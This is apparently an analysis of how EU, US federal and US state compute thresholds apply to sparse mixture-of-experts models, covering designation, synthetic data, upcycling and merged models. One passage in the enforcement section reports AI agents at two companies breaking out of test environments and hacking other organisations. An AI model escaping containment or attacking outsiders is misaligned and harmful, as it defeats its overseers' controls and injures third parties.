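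When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act. These include training compute, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the number of users. *Recital 111* also treats a model's reach in the EU market as a possible source of systemic risk in its own right. A model with a low operation count can therefore still be designated.

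The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment at least six months after the designation, and only for objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed 10^25 if its provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case, the duties apply from the day the model met the legal test, and the Commission can fine the provider.

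DeepSeek made this a practical question in early 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law that "DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He added that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could designate a model based on its capabilities. His reference to "frontier capabilities" is close to the wording of the legal test, since a model with such capabilities would by definition match the most advanced ones. But a comment to a journalist has no legal effect, and Regnier did not commit the Commission to designating any DeepSeek model. Out-Law called it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider doing so.

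The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025. According to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, it must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, though it may withhold trade secrets. Such a list would show outsiders whether the Commission considers factors other than compute. The Commission did not name any designated models when it announced in August 2026 that enforcement was starting.

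Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold doesn't need to be perfect because the Act also allows designation. This is a fair reading of the Act, but the threshold applies automatically, whereas designation requires officials to notice a model, assemble evidence about it and defend a decision that the provider may dispute. For sparse models below 10^25, the law's effectiveness therefore depends on the Commission's willingness to do this.

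### The review of the 10^25 figure

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative process.

The threshold is hard to adjust because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. In the same statement to Out-Law, Regnier said that large numbers of models had probably already passed 10^25, which suggests raising it. But equally capable models now need fewer operations, as DeepSeek's results show, which suggests lowering it.

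Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

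Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The Joint Research Centre (2025), which published their study that October, expected the findings to inform policy under the Act.

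A threshold of 10^26 would reduce the Commission's workload, but a larger number of sparse models would be covered only if the Commission designated them. A model with DeepSeek-V3's architecture would have to train on 400 trillion tokens to cross that threshold. To include DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would have to fall below 4 × 10^24, which would also bring in many general-purpose models that are nowhere near the frontier. Erben and colleagues warn that any reduction would greatly expand the number of models in scope.

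The review has moved slowly. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026. This order is unfortunate for the regulation of sparse models, because if the Commission raised the compute threshold before it had worked out how to measure capabilities, the models most likely to fall below the new threshold would be the ones that most need to be assessed by their capabilities.

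Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update. That summer the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the amendments mostly concerned other problems, such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They left the 10^25 figure in Article 51 unchanged, and no delegated act appears to have altered it by early December 2026.

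### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and uses these powers if the discussions are not enough.

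Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so this later deadline applies if V3 was on the EU market before the 2025 cut-off.

The Commission took the first known enforcement steps in October 2026, when it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. These steps were unrelated to compute. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

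*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and other groups, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the ones about compute.

Erben and colleagues suggest checking reported compute against each model's performance and investigating any model that does unusually well for its compute. This would flag a provider that had understated its compute, but also an honest provider with a very efficient sparse model. The false alarm would still be useful, because the Commission should consider designating a model that performs far better than its compute predicts.

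## US federal and state thresholds of 10^26 operations

The federal government introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023 and no longer applies it, but California and New York have since written it into state law. None of the definitions mentions mixture-of-experts models, so the threshold's effect on sparse models depends on what each definition counts.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of their adversarial tests.

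The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which models these duties covered and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

The order counted integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training in a whole-number format. It referred to the computing power used to train a model but did not specify whether that included later fine-tuning or the generation of synthetic data.

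The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required "at least tens of billions of parameters" but, like Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, did not specify total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B would meet this requirement with its 30.5 billion total parameters, but not with its 3.3 billion active ones. The ambiguity hardly mattered at the threshold of 10^26 operations, because a model with 10 billion active parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach it. It could have mattered for biological models, because a model of the same size would reach their threshold of 10^23 after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

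Companies also had to report large computing clusters, defined as those with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days. This duty did not depend on the model's architecture. A company that used such a cluster to train a sparse model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have had to report the cluster to the government, but not the model.

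The order did not exempt open models from reporting. It also asked the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of releasing weights and to report within 270 days. The report, published in July 2024, led to monitoring of open models rather than restrictions.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the legal database Counsel Stack records.

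### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty. The rule would have required American companies to report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months.

The proposal applied the 10^26 threshold to a training run, whereas the order had applied it to a model. Under a literal reading of the proposal, a developer could have trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it in a separate run with another 4 × 10^25 without exceeding the threshold. The proposal did not exempt open models.

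Under the proposal's definition of a large cluster, companies were to state computing speed "without sparsity". Sparsity here is a feature of some chips that skips multiplications by zero, which manufacturers use to advertise higher peak speeds. It is unrelated to the experts and routers in mixture-of-experts models. The bureau never finalised the rule.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, came out five days before Biden left office. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The bureau would normally have refused a licence, with exceptions for organisations based in the United States and 18 allied countries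 or territories. The requirement also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

The bureau justified the threshold by citing a consensus among researchers that more compute is associated with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Heim and Koessler attached the same condition to their argument for compute thresholds. Dense and sparse models have different architectures, so this justification does not cover comparisons between them. The bureau acknowledged that better measures of capability might become available and committed to considering them.

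#### How the rule counted operations

This is the most detailed American definition so far. Developers had to include the forward and backward passes of pre-training and all later training, but not collecting and selecting data. They also had to count the operations regardless of "the implementation and hardware limitations", which suggests a count based on the model's design rather than on the chips' activity.

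The rule illustrated this by deriving the formula 6ND for a model with a single "densely connected layer". It included no sparse example, but its general instruction was to count the operations that training requires, so the correct count for a sparse model used active parameters, as under the European guidelines.

The treatment of synthetic data was much stricter than the EU's in one respect. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished text generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model.

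In the earlier example, a hypothetical company's dense teacher, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, generates a trillion tokens for a sparse student, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. If the student trains on the teacher's text once, that text makes up about 7% of its training, and the American count is 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The European count is higher, at 2.6 × 10^24, because it includes generating the text. If the student trains on the text twice within the same 15 trillion tokens, the share rises to about 13%, and the American count rises to 3.3 × 10^25 because it now includes the teacher's whole training. The European count does not change.

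Such a sharp jump gives developers a reason to stay at 9%, or to spread the work over several teachers, although the rule did count the training of the largest model when several unpublished models together supplied more than 10%. Still, the rule was a serious attempt to attribute a teacher's compute to its student, which neither the EU guidelines nor the state laws now do.

#### Open models and further training

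The bureau exempted models with published weights. It argued that no known open model had reached 10^26 operations, and that for the time being the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. A model derived from an open one was also exempt unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a drafting error.)

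Closed models could also be exempt if they were less powerful than the best open model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. It set the cutoff at the number of operations needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence.

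Sparsity would have affected this exemption indirectly. If published sparse designs had made it possible to match the best open model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the exemption would have covered only models already below the 10^26 threshold, and more closed models would have remained under control. The bureau specified that later improvements in algorithms should not lower the calculated number of operations, so the result depended on which methods were public when officials made the calculation.

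#### The rule's unusual legal status

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that officials would not enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement.

The repeal has been slow. The blog Chemical Facility Security News reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to a 2025 planning entry, that rule would have repealed parts of the Diffusion rule.

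Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, whether the 2025 announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action it could review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the relevant statute. At the time of that decision, the Diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a federal control at 10^26 operations formally remained in place, although officials had been instructed not to enforce it.

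### What replaced the federal thresholds

The Trump administration's main substitute is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which bases its threshold on capability instead of compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a classified set of tests used to determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on what it can do in cyber operations. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials.

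A sparse model that is good at hacking can therefore be covered regardless of how many operations its training took. But the framework is voluntary. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that participating developers may give agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The order focuses on cyber risks, whereas the 2023 order also covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control.

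The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bring back the earlier threshold. It defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and it would require developers to submit such systems to a federal evaluation programme before deployment.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills before the House and Senate in September 2026. One of the more ambitious is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, considers it a candidate for the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

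### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets out the definition. A frontier model is one that:

- produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks;
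- has been trained on a broad data set;
- took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train.

The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later. The 2023 order left open whether this later training counted. The rule matters for sparse models because developers often add a good deal of reinforcement learning to them.

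California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether generating private training text counts, as it does under the European rule. The definition also does not specify whether reinforcement learning includes the operations used to write answers or only those used to learn from them. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers both, since the learning cannot happen without the answers. California provides no counting method like the Commission's annex and states no margin of error.

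The law requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The revenue test can only narrow the law's reach. A company must be a frontier developer to count as a large frontier developer, so a firm with revenue of $100 billion has no duties under these provisions if all its models stay below 10^26 operations. If one of its models exceeds that threshold, the others remain outside the law. California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a particular model.

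The legislature knew that this might leave gaps. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary (*California SB 53*, 2025, as reproduced by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory). A very efficient sparse model could fit either description, although one that performed as well as the leading models would be behind the frontier only in the number of training operations.

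SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider technical developments and thresholds used elsewhere. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

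These last criteria favour keeping a count of operations over a capability test, but the technical developments favour a capability test if sparse models now do more with each operation. The department only makes recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, and signed an amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

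The amendment replaced almost all of the original text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and a client alert on JD Supra describe the earlier definitions, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the new ones.

| | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | More than 10^26 operations |
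| Model distilled from a frontier model | Also a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million | No separate clause |
| Large developer | More than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on all of them | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |

Removing the $100 million condition made the law slightly broader. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. That number would have risen every year as chip prices fell.

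The loss of the distillation clause matters much more for sparse models. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, or about $5.6 million at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Suppose another company used the same budget to train a sparse student on the outputs of a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations. The original law would have treated the student as a frontier model, even though its own training used only about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the general threshold. Under the amended law, the student is far below the threshold, and the definition does not attribute the teacher's compute to it.

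One weakness of the distillation clause was that it required proof that a student model had learned from a particular teacher model. A developer that trained on web text might not know how much of it came from a frontier model. But the clause addressed one of the main ways to make a small model unusually capable, and it is hard to see a technical reason for dropping it. New York more likely dropped it to match California.

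The new definition of a frontier model closely follows California's. It counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". How this works when someone else trained the preceding model is a separate problem. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to exceed 10^26 operations, even before the run reaches that threshold.

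Open models are not exempt. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to others for copying or modification, which fits the release of weights. Accredited universities in New York are exempt for academic research.

Some of New York's duties are stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must file an ownership disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of a new supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All of these provisions apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations.

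From 2028, the new office will publish an annual report in which it can recommend changes to the law. This arrangement is looser than California's because it doesn't require the office to reconsider the 10^26 figure specifically.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state thresholds through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override some of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained in force.

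Members of both parties have since drafted such legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One safety group objected that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. In exchange, the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models.

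The effect of a federal law on sparse models would depend mainly on what replaced the state thresholds. A power to block unsafe models could apply to any architecture, unless the law limited it to models above a certain number of operations. A law that copied the 10^26 definition would extend the present gap to the whole country. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 would be most of what remained.

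New York has prepared for a milder outcome by letting its new office recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's. Developers could then comply with the federal rule instead and avoid duplicate reports, but the state's definition of a frontier model would stay the same.

### One sparse model under the American definitions

Consider a large sparse model with 2 trillion total parameters, of which 100 billion are active, trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

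6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than twice the European threshold, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. It is less than a quarter of the American threshold, so neither California nor New York would treat the model as a frontier model, whatever its developer's revenue, and the 2023 order would not have required a report on it. Adding 20% for attention and the other omissions in the simple formula, as for DeepSeek-V3, gives 2.9 × 10^25, which does not change the model's status under any of these rules.

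A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would pass 10^26 operations after 8.3 trillion tokens. The sparse model would need another 7.6 × 10^25 operations to reach that threshold, and its developer could add them in several ways.

| Change | Amount needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| More training text | 127 trillion more tokens, for a total of 167 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning on every answer the model writes | 95 trillion generated tokens |
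| Reinforcement learning on the best tenth of the answers | 292 trillion generated tokens |
| More active parameters, with the same 40 trillion tokens | 417 billion instead of 100 billion |

The second row counts the compute for both writing the answers and learning from them. At 20,000 tokens per answer, 95 trillion tokens is nearly five billion answers. Reinforcement learning on that scale would account for 76% of the model's total compute. If the share were about 20%, as estimated for DeepSeek-R1, the example model would total 3.0 × 10^25 operations. If the developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original training run, the total would be 4.8 × 10^25, which is under half of the threshold.

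In the third row, the result depends on how a state interprets its definition. If the operations used to generate answers count, 292 trillion generated tokens bring the model to 10^26. If only the operations used for learning count, the same programme adds 1.75 × 10^25, for a total of about 4.2 × 10^25. Neither state's definition makes clear which reading is right, and for a developer near the threshold, the reading would determine whether the law applied.

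The abandoned Diffusion rule could have put the model over the threshold without any further training. If an unpublished teacher, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, had written 5 trillion of the model's 40 trillion training tokens, its share would have exceeded 10% of the training. The developer would then have had to add the teacher's compute, for a total of at least 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and the model's weights would have needed an export licence if they were closed. The state definitions do not count the teacher's training.

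## Models built from other models: upcycling, merging and further training

Developers can build a sparse model from trained weights, their own or another company's, instead of starting from random ones. They can add experts, merge several models or continue training. The finished model's operation count then includes the operations used to train the original weights as well as those used to build on them, and the model's legal status can depend on how a law treats the earlier operations.

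### Turning a dense model into a sparse one

Upcycling converts a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Choose which layers of the dense model to convert. They usually converted half.
2. Copy the feed-forward network in each chosen layer several times. The copies are the experts.
3. Add a router with random weights to each converted layer.
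4. Copy all the other weights, including attention, unchanged.
5. Continue training.

The new model can begin with the old one's abilities because identical experts produce identical outputs. If the router gives two experts the proportions 0.73 and 0.27, the layer's output is 0.73 · F(x) + 0.27 · F(x) = F(x), where F is the original network. The experts then diverge because the router sends each one different tokens to learn from.

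This works exactly only if the proportions of the selected experts add up to one. Some routers calculate proportions over all the experts before dropping the low-scoring ones, which shrinks the output. He, Khattar and colleagues at Nvidia still got better results with that order after scaling up the experts' weights to compensate (*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, 2024).

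Many current sparse models use experts much smaller than a dense feed-forward network, so a developer can't make each expert by copying the whole network. He et al. cut the network into eight slices and copied each slice eight times, which gave 64 experts. They set up the router to pick one copy of every slice initially. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists this method as a built-in feature of Nvidia's training software. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a different method, which started each of a model's 128 small experts with a random selection of 1,024 of the dense network's 14,336 internal units.

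### How much upcycling helps

Komatsuzaki and colleagues compared upcycling with further training of the same dense model. Their upcycled language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than the dense originals on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after 46% to 55% extra training. For one image model, a gain of one percentage point took 13% extra training with upcycling and 58% without it. They found upcycling highly effective when the extra training was between 10% and 60% of the original training.

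He and colleagues tested a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B, which Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained a dense version and two upcycled versions on another trillion tokens.

| Model | Validation loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 1.623 | 59.3% |
| Dense, 1 trillion more tokens | 1.377 | 65.3% |
| Upcycled, 8 of 64 small experts per token | 1.320 | 66.2% |
| Upcycled, 2 of 8 full-size experts per token | 1.306 | 67.6% |

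The first upcycled version used the same number of operations per token as the dense one, so the fair comparison is between its 66.2% and the dense version's 65.3%. Most of the improvement over the original came from the extra text. The second upcycled version did better partly because it used more operations per token.

Both gains took little compute relative to the original training, which used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula 6ND. The first upcycled version added an eighth of that. The second added less than a quarter, because running two full-size experts doubles only the feed-forward part of the computation.

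Upcycling looks much less attractive if the compute used to train the dense model is counted. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a sparse language model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after using about 120% of the dense model's training compute. *OLMoE* (2024) reports a similar test with a 1-billion-parameter dense model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. In that test, the model trained from scratch caught up after using less than 100% of the dense model's training compute, and the Allen Institute chose not to upcycle.

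Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They trained dense models of up to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after upcycling, and the other symbols are positive constants. More dense training gives the upcycled model a better start, but the term α₃ log D₁ makes its loss fall more slowly afterwards. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a thoroughly trained network are already close to their best settings, which makes specialising hard. The researchers acknowledge they have no theory for the term.

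The head start from upcycling can disappear. For a model with eight experts copied from a 1-billion-parameter dense model, the break-even point is about 4 billion tokens. A dense model trained on 4 billion tokens, upcycled and trained on another 4 billion, only matches a sparse model trained from scratch on 4 billion. Liew and colleagues conclude that a developer without a trained model should train a sparse model from scratch, which gives a better result for the same total compute.

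A developer therefore has little reason to upcycle to reduce a cumulative operation count. Upcycling saves operations mainly when the dense model already exists, and it lowers the legal count only if the law excludes the operations used to train that model.

Newer methods try to make the experts differ from the start. *SPRI* (2026) notes that exact copies lack diversity, while random changes can damage what the dense model has learned, so it divides components of the original weights among the experts instead. *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) freezes the dense network and learns several masks, each of which switches off part of the network and acts as an expert. This makes the model sparse without storing separate weights for each expert. In the main design, a token passes through two half-networks, which takes about as much feed-forward arithmetic as one full network.

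### Experts trained separately and then joined

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes a method for training experts separately before combining them in one sparse model. A developer makes several copies of a trained dense model and trains each on a different subject, such as code or mathematics. The developer then merges the copies, keeping their feed-forward networks as separate experts and averaging their attention weights into a single set. In a final round of training, the router learns which expert suits each token.

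The copies don't need to communicate during training, so they can be trained on separate clusters. *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), a later paper with the same short title as Komatsuzaki's, cites evidence that this method is more efficient than plain copying, but also a finding that the advantage shrinks as training continues.

Organisations can also split the work between them. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each expert trains on its own data set, alongside a frozen copy of the original model so that it will fit with the others later. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends separate training to the later stages, including reinforcement learning. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) removes the final training round. It averages the shared weights and calculates the router's weights with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no backward passes.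 Joining the models this way uses almost no training compute.

### How the EU counts inherited weights

Under the European Commission's guidelines, cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train any weights that a developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point. Upcycling clearly uses a dense model's weights as a starting point, so an upcycled model's total includes the compute used to train the dense model, even if another developer trained it, plus the compute for all later training.

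The guidelines do not specify how to count the compute used to train a shared ancestor of a merged model. Suppose a dense model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a developer trains four copies with another 1 × 10^24 each before merging them. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the ancestor is counted once, which is below the European threshold of 10^25, but 2 × 10^25 if it is counted once per copy. The first figure is surely right, because the chips performed the ancestor's training operations only once, but a developer who added up the totals of four separate models would get the second.

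The inherited compute helps determine a model's class. The Commission uses a separate one-third criterion to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model has any duties. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the criterion never applies to the original provider, whose later versions all belong to the same model.

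The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only an indicator of such a change. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra text takes more operations, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

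If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed one:

| Original model | Modification that makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|
| Training compute known or possible to estimate | More than a third of it |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | More than a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | More than a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

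The substitutes are usually stricter than the normal rule, because most models in each class used more compute than the number the Commission derives them from, so a modifier has good reason to find out the real figure. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk despite its low compute. If it designated DeepSeek-V3, a third of the real figure would be about 1.3 × 10^24, and the substitute would be more lenient because it is more than twice as high.

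A modifier who becomes a provider normally has duties only for the modification. It must document the changes and have a copyright policy and a public summary for the data it added. But if the original model is already in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

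### A worked example of the one-third criterion

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A second company upcycles it into a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, about the size of Mixtral 8x7B, and trains it further.

| | 2 trillion more tokens | 3 trillion more tokens |
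|---|---|---|
| Compute for the modification | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Share of the original compute | 25% | 37% |
| Cumulative compute | 7.9 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Second company becomes a provider | No | Yes |

The model's total size rises almost sevenfold in both cases, but the calculation does not include size. The second company becomes a provider after training on about 2.7 trillion tokens. If it stops at 2 trillion, the Act requires technical documentation only for the dense model with 7 billion parameters, not for the sparse one.

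If the second company could not find out or estimate the original compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and it would become a provider after training on only 430 billion tokens. In practice, it could easily estimate the compute of an open model with a published token count. If the first company did the upcycling itself, it would already be the provider and would have to update its documentation however little compute it used.

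The experiments above suggest that the Commission set the criterion rather high for upcycling. One third is in the middle of the range in which Komatsuzaki and colleagues found upcycling most effective, and both of Nvidia's upcycled models were below it. But an improvement from 59% to 67% on an exam does not necessarily change a model's risks, so leaving such models alone may be reasonable.

The example also shows that upcycling does little to keep a cumulative count low. According to Liew and colleagues' fitted formulas, a similar sparse model trained from scratch would match the 2-trillion-token version after roughly 3 trillion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The upcycled model's cumulative count is more than three times that. The from-scratch estimate is only rough, because it extrapolates far beyond the model sizes and token counts they tested.

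### Composer 2 and its Kimi base

Composer 2 is a coding model released in March 2026 by Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open sparse model with 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. Cursor continued pre-training it, mostly on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

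Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest came from Cursor's own training, which therefore used about three times the original compute, or nine times the minimum under the one-third criterion.

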